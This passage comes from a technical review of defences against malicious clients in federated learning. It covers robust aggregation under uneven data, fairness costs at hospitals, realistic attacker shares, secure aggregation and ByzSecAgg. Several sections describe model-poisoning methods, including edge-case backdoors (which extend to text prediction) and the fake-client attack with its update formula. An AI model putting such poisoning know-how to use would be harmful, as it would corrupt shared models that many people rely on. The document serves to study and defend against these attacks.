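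Bucketing did do well against the mimic attack, which its inventors designed it to counter. It raised the median's accuracy under this attack from 64% to 94%, and mixing raised it to 97%. The trimmed mean's improvement is harder to explain, because its κ was already of the best possible order without mixing. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis, rather than a worst-case one, would explain it.

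### Uneven data in recent tests

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still report large losses when clients hold very different data. Wang and colleagues sorted some of the MNIST images by digit before dividing the dataset among 20 clients, and varied the share they sorted. With half the images sorted, the bucketed rules failed against an enlarged version of the attack from *Fall of Empires* when there were more than four attackers. The same rules tolerated at least six attackers without bucketing, and with mixing they kept high accuracy even against nine.

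When 30% of clients were malicious, mixing helped if at most 60% of the images were sorted, but it failed above 80%. Honest clients then differ so much that a client's nearest neighbours may well include attackers.

The next table gives the rules' lowest accuracy across six attacks, with six of the 20 clients malicious. Guessing would give about 10%.

| Rule | 50% sorted | 60% sorted | 70% sorted |
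|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 9.6% | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.4% | 33.6% | 10.3% |
| Median | 86.8% | 52.8% | 9.2% |
| Centred clipping (Huber form) | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Truncated quadratic | 93.4% | 92.5% | 92.1% |

The last row shows the group's own rule, which excludes every update beyond a threshold. It did best against attackers who sent conspicuously large vectors. Against the attack by Baruch and colleagues, whose updates stay within the spread of honest ones, it reached 92.1% with 70% of the images sorted, while centred clipping reached 94.0%. None of the six attacks targets the new rule's threshold.

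In their most uneven CIFAR-10 test, Parsa and colleagues gave about 90% of each class's images to one group of clients. When 40% of the clients were malicious and reversed their gradients, FedLAW reached 59.4% accuracy and the next best method 56.2%. The geometric median and centred clipping diverged with or without bucketing, which could not have helped against this share of attackers.

They also identify a problem that would remain even if the server removed every malicious client and no honest ones. The remaining clients may hold few examples of some class, and if the server weights them equally, the model learns that class poorly. Learned weights are meant to correct this.

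### What robust rules cost individual hospitals

Most of these experiments divide a standard dataset artificially among dozens of clients. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) used medical data that was already divided among the institutions that collected it. The three tasks were diagnosing heart disease with data from four hospitals, predicting breast-cancer survival with data from six regions, and classifying skin lesions with images from six centres. The sites varied greatly in size. One centre held 53% of the skin images, and the Swiss hospital contributed only 30 of the 486 heart patients used for training.

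The study compared eight aggregation rules in 54,214 training runs. Every site took a turn as the attacker, and so did every pair of sites wherever a robust rule was valid against two attackers. To measure how much the defences lower scores when there is no attack, Malkani also ran them with only honest sites, with the server still set to tolerate one attacker. The table gives the average score for each task and the score of the worst-served site. The breast-cancer score is the percentage of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly, and the skin score is accuracy averaged over the types of lesion. All sites had equal weight.

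| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.9 / 66.6 | 82.0 / 64.3 | 49.6 / 43.8 |
| Median | 72.8 / 69.8 | 79.2 / 65.6 | 44.3 / 37.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 / 69.8 | 80.5 / 66.3 | 46.5 / 39.5 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 / 65.8 | 79.7 / 64.4 | 44.2 / 37.8 |
| Krum | not valid | 69.0 / 51.1 | 23.2 / 17.7 |
| Multi-Krum | not valid | 81.2 / 63.8 | 48.0 / 36.8 |
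| Centred clipping | 73.4 / 70.7 | 81.9 / 64.3 | 49.4 / 43.5 |

On the skin images, the worst-served centre lost four to seven points under most robust rules and 26 under Krum. Centred clipping barely reduced performance on any task, probably because it shortens unusual updates instead of discarding them.

The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping all reduced the influence of whichever site sent the most distant updates, which was not always a small one. In the heart data this was the Swiss hospital, which had between a half and two thirds of an equal share of influence. In the skin data it was the largest centre. The median and the geometric median gave it less than half of an equal share, while the smallest centre had about 1.6 times its share. The geometric median raised the smallest centre's accuracy from 76.6% to 91.3% but lowered the average over all the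 images.

Giving an honest client less influence does not always make results worse. In the heart data, the median gave less weight to the Swiss hospital but improved both the average score and the score of the worst-served hospital.

Weighting sites by their number of patients raised the average scores of plain averaging, but with the median it let the largest skin centre determine the whole model. A weighted median is the value at which the running total of the weights reaches one half, and this centre had 53% of the weight, so the median was always its value. A second centre's accuracy fell from 74.3% under weighted averaging to 43.1%, and a third's from 48.8% to 33.5%. The five smaller centres would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving the federation. The weighted geometric median had the same problem.

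Attacks can also hurt one site while barely changing overall accuracy, so an operator who watches only overall accuracy could miss the harm. On the heart data, Malkani had one hospital shift its update by one standard deviation, a version of the attack by Baruch and colleagues. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under the median but only 0.3 under plain averaging.

Part of the loss in such tests occurs because the attacker's honest data are missing. Malkani measured this part by leaving the site out. When the largest skin centre attacked, the unweighted median lost 7.5 points because the centre's honest data were missing and another 3.8 because of the false updates. The weighted median lost 25.1 points from the false updates alone.

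The groups of four heart hospitals and six larger-scale sites are both too small for bucketing to help much. Four hospitals make only two buckets of two, so one attacker can contaminate half the buckets. Six sites make three buckets, which is enough to handle one attacker but not two. The study is also limited because it trained only simple linear models, and because the breast-cancer test data include just 32 deaths, which makes the regional scores noisy.

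### Backdoors among rare inputs

Attackers can also use rare data to hide a backdoor. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduced *edge-case backdoors*, which make a model misclassify inputs that seem easy but rarely occur in training or test data. When carefully tuned, the attacks worked on image classification, character recognition, text prediction and sentiment analysis.

Suppose a few malicious clients hold 7s written in an old style of handwriting and label them as 1s. Hardly any honest client has such digits, so few honest updates push the model back towards the right answer. The server's test images do not include them either, so the measured accuracy stays the same. The pixel-square backdoor of Baruch and colleagues needed an artificial mark on the image, but these inputs are legitimate, and an ordinary user might submit one.

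*Attack of the Tails* also argues on theoretical grounds that defence is difficult. It shows that, in general, a model that resists backdoors must also resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. Making models resist these is a major unsolved problem. The paper further argues that no efficient method is likely to detect whether a model contains a backdoor.

The paper warns of serious consequences for fairness, and swamping could be one cause. An archive that labels the same old digits correctly would also send an unusual update, because it trains on inputs that other clients lack. An outlier test strict enough to reject the attackers may reject the archive too. The model would then avoid the backdoor but fail to learn to read the old digits.

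## Production federated learning: few attackers and hidden updates

Experiments on robust aggregation usually let attackers control 20% to 50% of the clients. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of its clients would control 250 million phones. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue that no real attacker comes close to this and that very simple defences are enough for federated learning on phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google.

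Some production systems also hide individual client updates from the server to protect privacy. This can make defence harder than in experiments, because most robust rules require access to those updates.

### Breaking into phones or feeding them false data

An *update-level* attacker breaks into a phone and can make it send any vector, as a Byzantine client can in the theory. A *data-only* attacker can only give the phone false training data, which the genuine software then turns into an update. Some updates are impossible to produce this way. The gradient of max(x, y) with respect to x, for example, is always 0 or 1, so no training data will make it 50, but an update-level attacker can write 50 into the message. A data-only attacker also cannot see the current model, so they have to choose the false data before training starts.

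Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an update-level attacker could control at most about 0.01% of clients and a data-only attacker about 0.1%. For Gboard, those limits would be 100,000 and a million phones.

Their main argument for such low numbers is cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, which comes to $2.5 million for 100,000 phones and more than $6 billion for 250 million. They could also rent hijacked phones or compromise a popular app. They would then have to evade malware scanners and keep their code compatible with an app that changes often. Anyone able to do all this could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach more than 10% of the clients, but would probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against a malicious server.

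These are plausible arguments, but the two percentages come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements of real attacks.

### Most rounds have no attacker

The server selects only a small sample of phones in each round. In the largest experiment, 34,000 simulated clients trained a model to recognise handwritten characters from the FEMNIST dataset, with 50 clients selected in each of 500 rounds. When 0.01% of clients are malicious, about three in total, only 0.4% of rounds include one. At 0.1%, or 34 clients, about 5% of rounds include at least one.

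The table shows the accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues report for plain averaging. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Data-only, 0.1% of clients | Update-level, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The last column hardly supports the paper's conclusion that even plain averaging is "highly robust" in practice. Two of the three models lose nine or ten points, and the paper calls a smaller drop, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a production system. A later section also gives different losses for FEMNIST, about two points for the update-level attack and five for the data-only one. The other two datasets had 1,000 and 5,000 clients, so 0.01% is less than one client, and it is unclear what their figures represent.

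Their accuracy measure also favours averaging. They report the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, but their update-level attackers multiply the malicious update by a number such as 10²⁰, which destroys an averaged model immediately. With three attackers among 34,000 clients, the server has an 89% chance of selecting at least one of them during 500 rounds. Cao and Gong (2022) object in *MPAF* that security is about the worst case, and that an attacker selected near the end of training can ruin the final model. An operator could restore a saved version, but the server might select the same attacker again.

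### A limit on length

The evidence is stronger for *norm bounding*, a simple defence that applies centred clipping around zero. The server shortens any update longer than a threshold τ to length τ, then averages all the updates.

To test it, Shejwalkar and colleagues designed a new update-level attack. The attackers train the model to make more errors, then scale the resulting update to do as much damage as possible under the server's aggregation rule. At the realistic fractions of malicious clients, this and earlier attacks reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point under norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. The drop stayed below one point in most settings even when 1% of the clients were malicious.

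Such light protection is enough because, if 0.1% of clients are malicious and each can contribute a vector of length τ, they move the average by at most 0.001τ per round in expectation. Over 5,000 rounds this adds up to at most 5τ, if honest updates don't correct it. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran a test of this length with 0.1% update-level attackers. Norm bounding lost less than five points, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost nothing.

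That comparison gives Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean an advantage, because the server knows how many attackers there are. The paper's description of Multi-Krum implies that the server knows the number for each round. If so, the trimmed mean drops nothing in most rounds and is the same as the plain average.

Norm bounding also takes much less computation. It computes only the length of each update, while Multi-Krum would have to compute 12.5 million distances between updates in a round with 5,000 clients. On FEMNIST, norm bounding even lost less accuracy than the trimmed mean when 10% of clients were malicious, which is far above the realistic range.

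Data-only attackers do more damage when they use more false data, so limiting the number of examples per client weakens them. The phone's software can enforce this limit because these attackers do not control the software. When each attacker had at most 100 times as much data as an average honest client, the attacks had a negligible effect on the robust rules. The effect on plain averaging varied by dataset.

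All of these results concern attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, not backdoors. According to the paper's appendix, attackers can use mislabelled data to plant a backdoor despite the best available defences.

### Fake clients

The estimates of 0.01% and 0.1% assume that attackers have to compromise real phones. Cao and Gong point out that attackers can instead use free Android emulators to run many imitation phones on an ordinary computer. Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded such *Sybil* attacks, in which one person poses as many participants. They argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before deploying federated learning.

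Fake clients have no real training data and know nothing except the models that the server sends them. In Cao and Gong's attack, they choose a random, useless model w′ and send

λ(w′ − w),

where w is the current model and λ is a large number. Every malicious update therefore points towards the same useless model, so the pushes add up over many rounds. Simpler attacks, such as sending random noise or reversing the model's last change, had little effect on the trimmed mean. Cao and Gong suspect that their pushes cancelled out from round to round. With 10% fake clients, the new attack reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy on the Purchase data by 32%, although the server knew how many fake clients there were.

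*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places this attack at one end of a range of attacks ordered by cost and impact, and calls it the simplest of its kind. Its cost depends on how well the server can tell a genuine phone from an emulator. Android offers a service that checks this, and attackers would have to get past it. A project that lets anyone join with software they can modify, such as a volunteer effort to train a language model, could not rely on such a check.

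Recent attack papers still assume far higher shares of malicious clients than the 2021 estimates. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025), the published version of PoisonedFL, assumes one fake client for every five genuine ones. *XFED* (2026) simulates 10,000 clients, samples 1% of them per round, and varies the malicious share from 1% to 30%. Even 1% is 100 times the estimate for hijacked phones, though an attacker using emulators might reach it.

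Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, largely support the earlier conclusion. They tested existing attacks on images, text and tables under more realistic conditions, and found that the results varied more between datasets and were less stable over time. Several attacks that had looked strong either stopped working or visibly damaged the model's ordinary accuracy. They also doubt that attackers can copy the statistics of honest updates, because the attackers would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might miss the round's deadline.

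Sampling is a large part of their argument. If a server picks ten of 100 clients in each round and an attack needs at least four malicious ones among them, the attacker must control about 70 clients to succeed 99% of the time. They also calculate that an attack lasting five consecutive rounds has only a 0.001% chance of happening when the server samples 10% of the clients, but this is the chance that one particular client is selected in all five rounds. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients needs only one of them to be selected in each round, and the chance of that happening five times in a row is about 13%.

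### Small groups of institutions

Sampling gives no protection to a consortium of four hospitals. One dishonest member is 25% of the clients and takes part in every round.

Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider update-level attacks impractical here. Banks and hospitals sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software, and a member that cheated would risk legal action. An outsider would have to stay inside an institution's systems throughout training, which is harder than stealing a database once. The researchers therefore simulated only attacks in which the institutions' customers or patients supply false data. These attacks had no effect even on plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions.

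This argument depends on incentives rather than on the aggregation rule. Contracts do not prevent faulty scanners or data preparation mistakes, and Malkani's simulations with hospital data showed that one bad update can do a lot of harm when there are so few clients.

### A server that sees only the sum

Even when training data stays on a phone, the server can sometimes reconstruct parts of it from the update the phone sends. *Secure aggregation* prevents this by revealing only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. In its basic form, each pair of clients agrees on a random number for every coordinate. One client adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the sum.

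Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3. A and B agree on 5, A and C on −2, and B and C on 7. The clients send:

- A: 0.9 + 5 − 2 = 3.9
- B: 1.0 − 5 + 7 = 3.0
- C: 1.3 + 2 − 7 = −3.7

The messages add up to 3.2, the same as the original updates, but each message looks random. If C were malicious and used an update of 100 instead of 1.3, its message would look just as random, and the sum would be 101.9. Real protocols use numbers from a very large range and can handle clients that drop out.

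The server can therefore compute an average, but not a median, a trimmed mean or the distances that Krum uses, and it cannot check the length of an update. Pillutla and colleagues worked around this for the geometric median, but only by assuming that malicious clients calculate their own weights honestly.

One compromise is to run secure aggregation within small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. *ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) describes the drawback of an earlier group-based method, in which small groups reveal more about their members and large groups make malicious updates harder to detect.

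### Norm bounds that clients prove

Norm bounding treats each update separately, so clients can shorten their own updates before hiding them. Malicious clients would skip this step, but the server can demand proof:

1. Each client shortens its update to length τ if necessary.
2. It publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the update without revealing it.
3. It adds a *zero-knowledge proof* that the committed update is no longer than τ. Such a proof convinces the server of this one fact and reveals nothing else.
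4. The server excludes clients whose proofs fail and obtains the sum of the remaining updates by secure aggregation. With a suitable kind of commitment, it can combine the individual codes into a code for the sum and check that the result matches.

In the ten-client example with a limit of 2, the two attackers could send at most 2 each, so the average would be 1.2 instead of 20.8. The server could also broadcast the previous aggregate and ask each client to prove that its update is within a set distance of it, which would turn the method into centred clipping. The proof has to cover every weight in the model, so it takes much more computation than clipping. It also doesn't stop malicious updates of normal length, which matter little when 0.01% of clients are attackers but a great deal when 20% are.

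### Multi-Krum on hidden updates

ByzSecAgg runs Multi-Krum without showing the server any individual update. It uses *secret sharing*, in which a client splits its update into pieces called shares and sends one to each of the other clients. Anyone with enough shares can reconstruct the update, but a few shares reveal nothing about it.

Suppose two clients have the updates 10 and 13. The first picks a random number, here 4, and forms the line 10 + 4x. The second picks −2 and forms 13 − 2x. Client number n receives the value of each line at x = n, but one point on a line is not enough to work out the update used to form it.

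The clients can still help the server work out how far apart the two updates are. Each client subtracts one share from the other and squares the result. Clients 1, 2 and 3 get 9, 81 and 225. These values lie on the curve (−3 + 6x)², and three points are enough for the server to find the curve. At x = 0 the curve equals 9, the squared distance between 10 and 13.

The full protocol works as follows:

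1. Each client rounds its update to whole numbers, cuts it into K parts and publishes commitments to them.
2. It sends every other client a share, which is only 1/K as long as the update. The recipients check the shares against the commitments.
3. It sends a second set of shares with the parts in reverse order. If an update has two parts a and b, the two sets correspond to a + bx and b + ax. Their product contains the term (a² + b²)x, so its coefficient is the squared length. The same calculation on the difference between two updates gives their squared distance.
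4. The clients compute these products for every pair of updates, add random terms that hide the other coefficients, and send the results to the server.
5. The server recovers all the distances, even if some clients send false results, and runs Multi-Krum.
6. The clients add up their shares of the selected updates, and the server recovers only the sum.

Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues compare this with BREA, an earlier protocol of the same kind. One of their scenarios has 1,000 clients and a model with 21.8 million weights. It allows for 100 attackers, 100 clients that pool what they know, and 200 that drop out. The table gives the amounts of data their formulas imply when K is 200, the largest value permitted.

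| Method | Numbers each client sends | Numbers the server receives | Size of all commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 21.8 million | 21.8 billion | none |
| BREA | 21.8 billion | 6.8 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| ByzSecAgg | 220 million | 0.45 billion | 1 million |

ByzSecAgg needs about a hundredth of BREA's communication per client, but still ten times as much as plain averaging. Each number a client sends also takes at least 32 bytes at the common 128-bit security level, instead of the usual four, so a client would send about 7 gigabytes per round. That might be acceptable for hospitals but not for phones.

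The server still learns the distance between every pair of updates. These distances show which clients have similar data, and a server that secretly controlled two clients could learn more. If one of its clients sent an update of all zeros and the other sent the same update with a 1 in one coordinate, the server could calculate an honest update's value in that coordinate from its distances to the two. This would reveal only a tiny part of an update with 21.8 million weights.

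### What a trimmed mean reveals

In *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?*, Yu, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) asked how much participants must reveal to compute a median or a trimmed mean exactly. They studied a network without a server, in which an adversary controls some participants and reads every message. The participants follow the protocol and do not encrypt anything.

For the median, the adversary always learns who holds the median value and whether each other participant's value is above or below it. For a trimmed mean that drops K values at each end, the adversary learns all 2K dropped values and who holds the least extreme one at each end. It also learns the sum of the honest values, or several partial sums if removing the corrupted participants would split the network.

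In the ten-client example with K = 2, this would expose the honest values 0.7 and 0.8 along with the attackers' two 100s. It would doubly disadvantage clients with unusual data, because the rule ignores their values and the protocol would reveal them. With 100 clients and K = 10, the protocol would reveal a fifth of the values in every coordinate, though mostly not which clients sent them.

Yu and colleagues call this the minimum possible leakage, but they assume that the protocol outputs the trimmed values as well as the average, and they exclude encrypted computation. In principle, a cryptographic protocol could output only the trimmed mean, but it would need more computation and communication.

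### Robust rules in software and in use

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that federated learning applications used in practice. They cited Gboard, Apple's work on personalising its software, IBM's platform and credit risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 14 software platforms for their 2026 paper, nine from industry and five from universities. Only three offered a robust aggregation rule:

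| Platform | Robust rules | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Federated Learning | Krum | yes |
| FederatedScope (Alibaba) | Krum, Bulyan and others | not listed |
| Flower (Cambridge) | Krum, Bulyan | yes |

The other 11 include Google's TensorFlow Federated and WeBank's FATE. The survey covers what the software can do, not whether any organisation trains a model with these rules switched on. It also does not cover whether the two platforms with both features can use them together, which would need a protocol like ByzSecAgg.

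Operators have a good reason not to use Krum, because it can lower accuracy even when nobody is attacking. In the 2021 comparison on CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients and no attack, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy and Bulyan 81.1%, while averaging, norm bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%.

Norm bounding may be more common than the survey suggests. Twelve of the 14 platforms support differential privacy, which adds noise to hide any one person's contribution. When it protects whole clients, it usually bounds the norm of each client's update before adding noise, so a deployment could have this defence without listing it as one. But if clients apply the bound themselves and the server cannot check their updates, the bound does not stop an attacker.
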